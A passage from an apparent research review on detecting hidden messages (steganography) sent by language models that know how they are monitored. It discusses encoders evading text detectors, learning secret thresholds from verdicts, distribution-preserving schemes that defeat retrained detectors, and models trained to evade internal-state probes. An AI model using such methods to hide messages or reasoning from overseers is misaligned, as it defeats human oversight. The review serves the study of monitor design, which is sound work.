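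In a further experiment, the encoder had four rounds to adapt on 48 answers. It could respond only to whether its message had arrived, as it never saw the detector's scores. An encoder that could switch to a different kind of hiding after a failure got 12 of the 48 messages through by the last round, while one that never switched got six through. This difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The detector also had an unusual advantage, because most of its training runs had included the same innocent answers and the encoder's original messages.

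The models that Skaf and colleagues trained to avoid forbidden words also adapted to a frozen monitor, so their success does not show how well they would perform against a stronger monitor.

### What a known detector leaves open

Suppose a detector flags 1% of texts sampled from a model. An encoder that can predict which texts the detector will flag can avoid them, and the detector will then catch none of its messages. This limit follows from the false positive rate alone, so it applies however well the detector performs against encoders that can't predict its output.

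An encoder that avoids flagged texts loses almost no capacity. In the four-token example, a text of 150 tokens can carry at most about 247 bits. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary texts, and those are as varied as the rest, avoiding them lowers that maximum by 0.08 bits. Under the same condition, a detector that flagged half of all ordinary texts would lower it by only one bit. These figures apply to an ideal encoder, and a practical one has to find texts that both pass the detector and carry the right message.

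The absence of flags is some evidence of hidden messages, because an innocent sender would occasionally trigger a false alarm and this encoder never does. If the false positive rate is f, each unflagged text adds log₂(1 / (1 − f)) bits of evidence.

| False positive rate | Ordinary texts left open | Evidence per unflagged text | Unflagged texts for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0014 bits | 6,900 |
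| 1% | 99% | 0.0145 bits | 690 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.152 bits | 66 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 10 |

This kind of evidence is therefore of very little use to a monitor who wants few false alarms. It also relies on the assumption that false alarms strike innocent senders at random. If false alarms depend on personal style, many innocent senders will never trigger one either.

### What retraining changes

Retraining can recover much of the performance a detector loses when an encoder changes its method. Wang and colleagues' synonym detector, for example, did much better against matrix coding once its training data included that code. However, the encoder's change in that experiment was not designed around the detector.

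Wilson and Ker's experiment on tweets comes closer to a real contest because one encoder used the detector's measurements. That encoder's changes stayed the hardest to detect even after the detector was retrained. Retraining therefore doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of knowing the detector, since some of what the encoder learns helps it leave a smaller trace, not just a different one.

Retraining a detector does not help against a scheme that preserves the model's distribution, because there is no statistical difference to learn. *ReTokSync* (2026) reports a test with 10,000 ordinary texts from a Llama model and 10,000 stego texts. Three neural detectors trained on 60% of them scored between 49.4% and 50.4%. The test set had 4,000 texts, so chance alone would move such a score by up to about 1.5 percentage points. The encoder needed no information about the detectors to evade them.

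A score of 50% can also mean that the detectors are weak. To check for this, *STEALTH* (2026) includes a second scheme, a deliberately coarse version of arithmetic coding that is known to distort the text's statistics. If the detectors struggle with that too, their failure against the main scheme is weak evidence that the scheme is hard to detect. The check showed that classifiers with access only to the text had little power.

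Retraining also changes which innocent texts the detector flags, so the monitor has to measure the false positive rate again for each version.

In work on images, *Natias* (2024) notes that a monitor who discovers an adaptive method can retrain the detector that the method targets or switch to a different one. The paper tests the method against three retrained detectors and two others that the encoder had not targeted.

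### Secret thresholds and random checks

Keeping the detector secret makes its output harder to predict, but how much this helps depends on the encoder. The detector flagged 49% of answers that used rank encoding, the crude code that Dimgba and Williams tested, at a false positive rate of about 1%. An encoder that could predict the detector's output might reduce that 49% to zero, so secrecy would help a lot. Text from a distribution-preserving scheme triggers the detector exactly as often as ordinary text does, about 1% of the time. Secrecy would keep the encoder from reducing that rate to zero, but could not raise it.

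An encoder that sees the monitor's verdicts may also be able to learn a secret threshold quickly. Identifying one of 1,000 possible values takes about ten bits, and each verdict can reveal up to one bit. Barni and colleagues describe the same danger with watermarks, where an opponent who can query a public detector may learn how to defeat the mark. A monitor can limit what the encoder learns by hiding its verdicts, but this is difficult if a flag visibly blocks or alters the message, as it did in the replay by Dimgba and Williams.

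In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a compromise in which the encoder knows how the detector works but not which innocent examples were used to set its threshold. This seems realistic, since monitors can publish a method without publishing their data. But the paper's results are placeholders because the experiment has not yet been run. No text experiment seems to have compared the same detector with and without secrecy, so the benefit of secrecy is still unmeasured.

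Random checks work on the same principle. Suppose a monitor has ten detectors that each flag a different 1% of ordinary texts, and secretly picks one for each text. The false positive rate stays at 1%. An encoder that knows only some of the detectors will sometimes be caught by the others, while one that knows all ten can still use the 90% of ordinary texts that none of them flags. But if the monitor later runs all ten on the sender's stored messages, the absence of flags builds up as evidence about ten times as fast as with one detector, and 66 texts are enough for 10 bits of evidence.

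The closest experiment comes from outside steganalysis, in research on detecting edited photographs. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) describes a detector that uses a random subset of its possible measurements. An attacker who doesn't know the subset has to target all of them, which takes more effort and may still fail.

Randomness helps only if it affects something the encoder needs to predict. Dimgba and Williams randomised how flagged answers were reworded but not which answers were flagged. Messages survived 10 of 312 random rewordings, compared with one of 104 fixed ones. With random rewording, the adaptive encoder got 13 messages through instead of 12. Random audits that recompute a model's output, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest, use randomness better because the encoder can't predict which answers the operator will check.

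### When both sides keep responding

The best example of repeated moves involves a detector that examines the model's internal calculations instead of its text. Westphal and colleagues trained models to leak secrets from their prompts, then fitted *probes*, simple programs that try to predict the secret from the numbers a model computes while it writes. In the leaking models, most probes for single bits of the secret were right 95% to 100% of the time at the final layer, compared with about 60% in unmodified models.

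In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each of which hid a 32-bit secret in 32 tokens. The researchers used two kinds of probe and flagged a model only if the probe's predictions were unusually good at every layer they tracked.

| Stage | Models flagged by the linear probe | Models flagged by the neural probe | Secrets recovered intact |
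|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to leak secrets | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 38–62% |
| Trained further to evade the linear probe | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 58–79% |
| Same evasive models, restricted prompts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | still high |

Together, the two probes flagged every model at the first stage. After further training, all five models evaded both, including the neural probe, which was not used in that training. The researchers fitted new probes to each model, so retraining the detector was not enough to restore detection. Using a type of detector that the encoder had not been trained against was not enough either.

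Changing the prompts let both probes extract the secrets again. The researchers argued that the evasive models mixed information about the secret with harmless variation in wording, which made it harder to extract. To reduce that variation, they tested the models on requests that all followed one template and differed only in topic.

The sequence ended there, so it's unclear whether the models could have adapted to the restricted prompts too. The monitor also needed prompts with known secrets. The researchers set the 5% false positive rate using unmodified models, so that rate doesn't show how often the test would flag a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose.

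No experiment on hidden messages in text appears to have tested a text-based detector against an encoder that knows the monitor. Ghanem has designed one to measure how quickly detection declines as an encoder revises its method over up to eight rounds, but there are no measurements yet. The closest work on text is on recognising machine writing. In *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), an attacker rewrites machine-written passages and uses the detector's verdict on each to improve later attempts, while the detector trains on the rewritten passages.

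Image research has a longer history of repeated tests. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Generating steganographic images via adversarial training*, trained an encoder, a receiver and a detector together, so that each improved in response to the others. Other image researchers have used game theory to try to calculate where such a contest would end. According to *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019), an early game-theory model gave the best strategy in a simple case. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) describes the mathematics as difficult and often far from practice, which is why researchers simulate the contest instead.

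### What adapting costs the encoder

Avoiding detection usually means hiding less. In the last round of the replay by Dimgba and Williams, the encoder that changed methods delivered 19 bits in 48 answers. All 19 bits came from synonym swaps, because none of the much longer rank-encoded messages survived. At that rate, sending a 128-bit cryptographic key would take more than 300 answers.

According to Ghanem, a total divergence of at most about 0.007 bits is enough to keep any detector's true positive rate within five percentage points of its false positive rate. The Huffman code in the four-token example exceeds that with its first token. An imperfect encoder must send very little to keep this guarantee.

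Adapting also requires the encoder to know whether each message arrived. The encoder in the replay had this information, but in practice the receiver would have to report back, which creates a second channel for the monitor to watch. The receiver must also be able to follow every change of method, or it can't decode the messages that evade the detector.

When Westphal and colleagues trained their models to evade probes, the average share of secrets recovered intact rose from 49% to 70%, partly because they had deliberately stopped the earlier training once the code worked well enough. But the models' average drop on six standard tests of ability also grew, from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points, and one model scored 19 points lower on a mathematics test than before any of this training. An operator might notice a drop that large, but probably not the smaller ones.

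### Which assumptions survive?

The table judges seven assumptions behind the detection results, for an encoder that is a capable language model and knows how people monitor it.

| Assumption | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hiding method is fixed | Fails | Encoders can switch methods or revise them automatically |
| Training samples of the method exist | Conditional | The monitor must be able to run the encoder or obtain labelled examples |
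| The cover distribution is known | Conditional | An operator can know it for a model's output, but nobody knows it for human writing |
| Hiding distorts the text's statistics | Fails | Exact schemes leave retrained detectors at about 50% accuracy |
| Evidence accumulates over texts | Conditional | Each text needs some trace, and the monitor must know who sent it |
| Encoder and receiver share a secret | Holds so far | Agents with no prior agreement on a method have not fully matched on an undetectable scheme |
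| The monitor is at least as capable as the encoder | Conditional | Access to the model can make up for less ability, but many monitors lack it |

Another assumption is that the encoding method is fixed. Researchers had two decades to study T-Lex, but an encoder built on a language model can change much faster. *Auto-Stega* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that finds hiding strategies, evaluates the results and keeps updating its collection. A detector trained on last month's method may therefore be out of date. The assumption still holds for a code trained into a model, because the attacker in that scenario loses access once the model is in use, and the monitor can take as long as it needs to study an unchanging encoder.

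**Training samples exist.** Nearly every neural detector learned from labelled stego texts. *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021) calls this "unusually favorable" to the monitor, but explains that nobody can train a detector without data. The assumption is sensible for testing an encoder, because a scheme that survives a well-informed monitor should survive a less informed one. But the detector's accuracy is then a poor guide to how well a monitor without samples would do. Even samples from a closely related method may not be enough, as Wilson and colleagues found with automatic and human-filtered tweets. An operator who suspects a model of hiding messages can generate any number of texts from it, but doesn't know which to label as stego texts.

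The assumption that the monitor knows the cover distribution is strongest where the monitor runs the model and knows the prompt and settings. Elsewhere it is weak, and an adaptive encoder can weaken it further by switching to a kind of writing that the monitor knows less well. Detectors of hidden images have the same weakness. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) reports that leading detectors did no better than guessing when the training and test images came from different collections. For text, Bai and colleagues found that a change of source was harder to handle than a change of code.

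Detection is especially difficult in a model's written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage by OpenAI's o3 that is worded so oddly that they can't tell whether it is a harmless habit or an attempt at a code. But not knowing the cover distribution can also hurt the encoder. Barni and colleagues note that perfect security is possible only if the encoder knows that distribution, which no one does for digital photographs. With language models, the encoder can know it wherever readers expect a model's output.

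The assumption that hiding a message distorts the text's statistics was safe for swapped synonyms, random bins and Huffman codes. It is not safe when an encoder controls how a program draws tokens and uses an exact scheme. Against such a scheme, an operator can record the seed and recompute the answer. The assumption remains useful against messages that models compose by themselves, such as those in Karpov's first-letter code.

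**Evidence accumulates.** Pooling evidence across texts is the monitor's best way to detect small payloads, and an imperfect encoder that knows about pooling is still subject to the square root law. An adaptive encoder can still slow detection. If a sender divides a set of texts equally among four methods that leave different traces, each trace appears in only a quarter of the texts, and a detector that looks for just one of them needs 16 times as many texts to be equally sure. Combining detectors for all four would reduce that to about four times as many. Ghanem points out a related problem, that monitors who analyze each session separately lose the evidence from earlier ones. Monitors can avoid this by keeping each sender's records together across sessions.

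**Encoder and receiver share a secret.** They must agree on a key, a method and settings, which gives the monitor a chance to prevent or discover the agreement. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to plan a scheme for communicating with a partner they could not consult. They collected 100 plans per model in each of eight settings. The plans often used the same general type of scheme. But when the task required an undetectable scheme, the plans never matched on every detail the receiver would need, even though the models were told they would have either a shared key or access to public keys.

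The result may not last. Rippin and colleagues gave the models no tools for this experiment, and they warn that a larger sample could produce matches. Copies of one model may also share habits, as the drawings by Claude Fable 5.1 suggest, and a model that hides reasoning from its overseers is both sender and receiver. The shared information need not be secret, since public-key methods exist for covert communication, and *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) notes that agents could use public keys to authenticate hidden messages. The assumption that two separate parties need some common arrangement still holds.

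**Detection assumes that the monitor is at least as capable as the encoder.** But detectors have fallen behind, since few of those that Yan and colleagues reviewed can use a large language model. The gap matters most for tests that depend on understanding a text, such as reading it for meaning or comparing a receiver with a sentinel.

Other tests need a much less capable monitor. The detector that recognised rank encoding so well used two models with about two and three billion parameters to judge text from models with seven billion. Recomputing an answer works however capable the encoder is, but it requires more than the finished text, so a social network inspecting posts written with someone else's model, for example, could not use it.

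A monitor can also benefit from storing messages. An encoder can adapt only to the detectors it knows when it sends a message, but the monitor can examine that message again years later. In image steganalysis, according to Barni and colleagues, larger sets of measurements and then neural networks steadily reduced the error rate on the same hiding method between 2011 and 2018. Better detectors could also reduce the error rate on stored text, provided the encoder left a trace.
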